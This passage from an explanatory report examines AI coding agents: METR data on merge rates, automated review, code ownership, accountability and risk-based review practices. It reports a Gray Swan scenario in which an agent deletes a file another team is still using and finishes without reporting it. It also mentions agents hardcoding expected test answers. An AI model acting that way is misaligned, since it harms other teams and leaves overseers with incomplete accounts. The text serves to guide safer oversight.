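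The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on so few human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent. The agents' passing changes would then be 46 to 68 percent as likely to be accepted as human ones, which is a clear gap at either end of the range.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- The code was wordy or did not follow the project's standards.
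- The change broke something else.
- The change did not properly solve the original problem.

The first reason is often a lack of information, because a project may never have written down its standards. The other two are faults that the tests missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after reviewers' comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the original human changes averaged only 17 lines and the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the evaluation easier. The newest model tested was more than a year old by December 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

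It is less clear whether the gap is widening. The share of changes that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference.

### Can agents take over the reviewing?

An automated reviewer does not have to be perfect to match human reviewers. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had previously accepted. An automated reviewer can also read every line and review a change within minutes, while the author still remembers it.

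Current trends favour automation. In a year, models have gone from clearly bad to borderline at designing evaluations, and agents already did most of the reviewing for OpenAI's million-line product. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop AI progress from speeding up further. That finding is indirect evidence about code review, but if a lack of human judgement were about to stop progress at AI companies, there should be some sign of it.

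The safety of automated review depends largely on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, only 4 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but the full 20 percent do when they always miss the same faults. Two copies of one model, given the same description of the task, are likely to share some mistakes. The agent that reviewed the rebuilt *Call of Duty* code had a related weakness, because it accepted the other agents' explanations instead of checking the original game.

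An automated reviewer's mistakes should be more independent if it uses a different model, or if it sees the requirement and the code but not the author's explanation. A team can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many each reviewer finds alone and how many they find together. If the automated reviewers miss fewer serious faults than people do, it is hard to justify reading every change by hand on the grounds that people are better at finding faults.

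### Must somebody understand the code?

People need to read code to understand a system as well as to review changes. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that code is a by-product of clarifying a problem, and that people cannot delegate understanding to AI. When an agent fails, somebody has to work out how the system behaves before they can repair it. A team that has never understood its system would have to start learning it during an outage.

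In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, the programmer Marty Lamb argues that writing code used to give programmers an understanding of it, because it is hard to write working code that you don't understand. When agents write the code, a team has to make a separate effort to understand it. Lamb suggests that before building something, a team should ask "Do we want to own this?" because ownership includes years of repairs and security work.

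Naur's account of programming as theory building supports both arguments. But none of the three requires people to understand anywhere near every line. Lamb wants systems made of understandable pieces, with boundaries that let people reason about the whole and look more closely where necessary. Ewerlöf accepts that nobody needs to read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway scripts.

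Hardly any programmers still read the machine instructions that compilers produce, because compilers are reliable. If agents became as reliable, people might stop reading source code too. But a compiler starts from a program with an exact meaning, while an agent usually starts from a request in ordinary language. If that request is ambiguous, even a reliable agent could build the wrong thing.

An agent can also explain code, which makes the code easier to understand. An engineer new to a billing system could ask why it rounds some amounts down and get an answer in seconds. The answer is valuable if the engineer can check it, for example by running a case whose result would differ if the explanation were wrong. If nobody can check it, the team is trusting the agent's account of the code instead of the code itself.

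Coding is among the areas where models have improved most, because computers can check so much of it. Ewerlöf therefore goes too far in claiming that it is one of the last areas that current models will take over. The argument about ownership does not depend on that claim. Even with a perfect programmer, the owner would still have to decide what the system should do next, which is hard to do well without a rough idea of what it does now.

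### Running the system and answering for harm

An agent can complete its task and still cause trouble in a live system, as one of Gray Swan's scenarios shows. The agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of prepared files that several teams share. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent had the technical ability but failed to respect the other team's needs. A permission rule could have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons.

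Agents' results on OpenAI's training runs suggest that they are more dependable when they watch a system and report on it. They waste only a few minutes if they raise a false warning, whereas data they delete by mistake may be lost permanently. Teams can therefore reasonably let agents read logs and propose repairs long before letting them change live data without approval.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey which found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding out why software failed and so benefits if companies believe that debugging is their biggest problem. The result is consistent with the longer reviews at firms that adopted agents, but it adds little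 independent evidence, especially since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own work.

Ewerlöf argues that a person has to be accountable for what an AI does, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI. This reason applies however capable the AI is. In law and business, people are often responsible for things they don't understand, although Ewerlöf says that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand". A hospital director, for example, answers for medical software without having read it. The director relies on engineers who can explain the risks and on evidence that the software works, so some skilled person still has to be able to judge that evidence. If nobody could, making a manager accountable for the system would satisfy a rule without making anyone safer.

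### Placing human effort by risk

A team can depend less on human attention by organising the work so that mistakes are easy to find and do little damage. The practices below are based on the ways agents fail, but no controlled trial has tested them together.

**Small changes.** A change with one purpose is easier to review and undo, but handling each change separately can reduce the savings from batching maintenance requests. A reasonable compromise is to have the agent study the code once for several related requests, then submit each change separately.

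Firm module boundaries let a reviewer concentrate on one module when a change stays inside it and leaves its interface the same. An automatic check can flag any change that crosses a boundary and send it to a person. Permissions should follow the same boundaries, so an agent that works on reports should have no access to the payment database.

**Independent tests.** A person or a separate agent should write tests from the requirement, without seeing the code. The agent that writes the code should not be able to edit the tests, and the team should hide some of them from it so that it can't easily hardcode the expected answers.

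In a **staged release**, the team gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and the new version fails on one in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 1,000 failures a day, while releasing it to 1 percent of users would cause about ten, which is enough to notice. A much rarer fault may not appear at that stage. A wrong tax calculation that produces no error message may go unnoticed for a long time, however many people it affects.

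Experts should focus their review on the changes where a mistake would cost the most. Suppose each change has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault, and an hour of review catches half of these faults. The hour saves $5 on average if a fault costs $500 to fix, and $5,000 if it costs $500,000. Reviewers who read every change equally closely would waste time on changes where faults are cheap to fix, and have too little left for the others.

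Ewerlöf lists several factors besides the type of business that determine how much damage a mistake does. More users mean more damage, and tight coupling lets one failure cause others. Isolating parts of a system contains the damage, and good monitoring shortens it. Program size affects the damage only indirectly. A 500-line program that controls a medical pump deserves closer human attention than a 500,000-line collection of internal reports, even if an agent could write the smaller program well.
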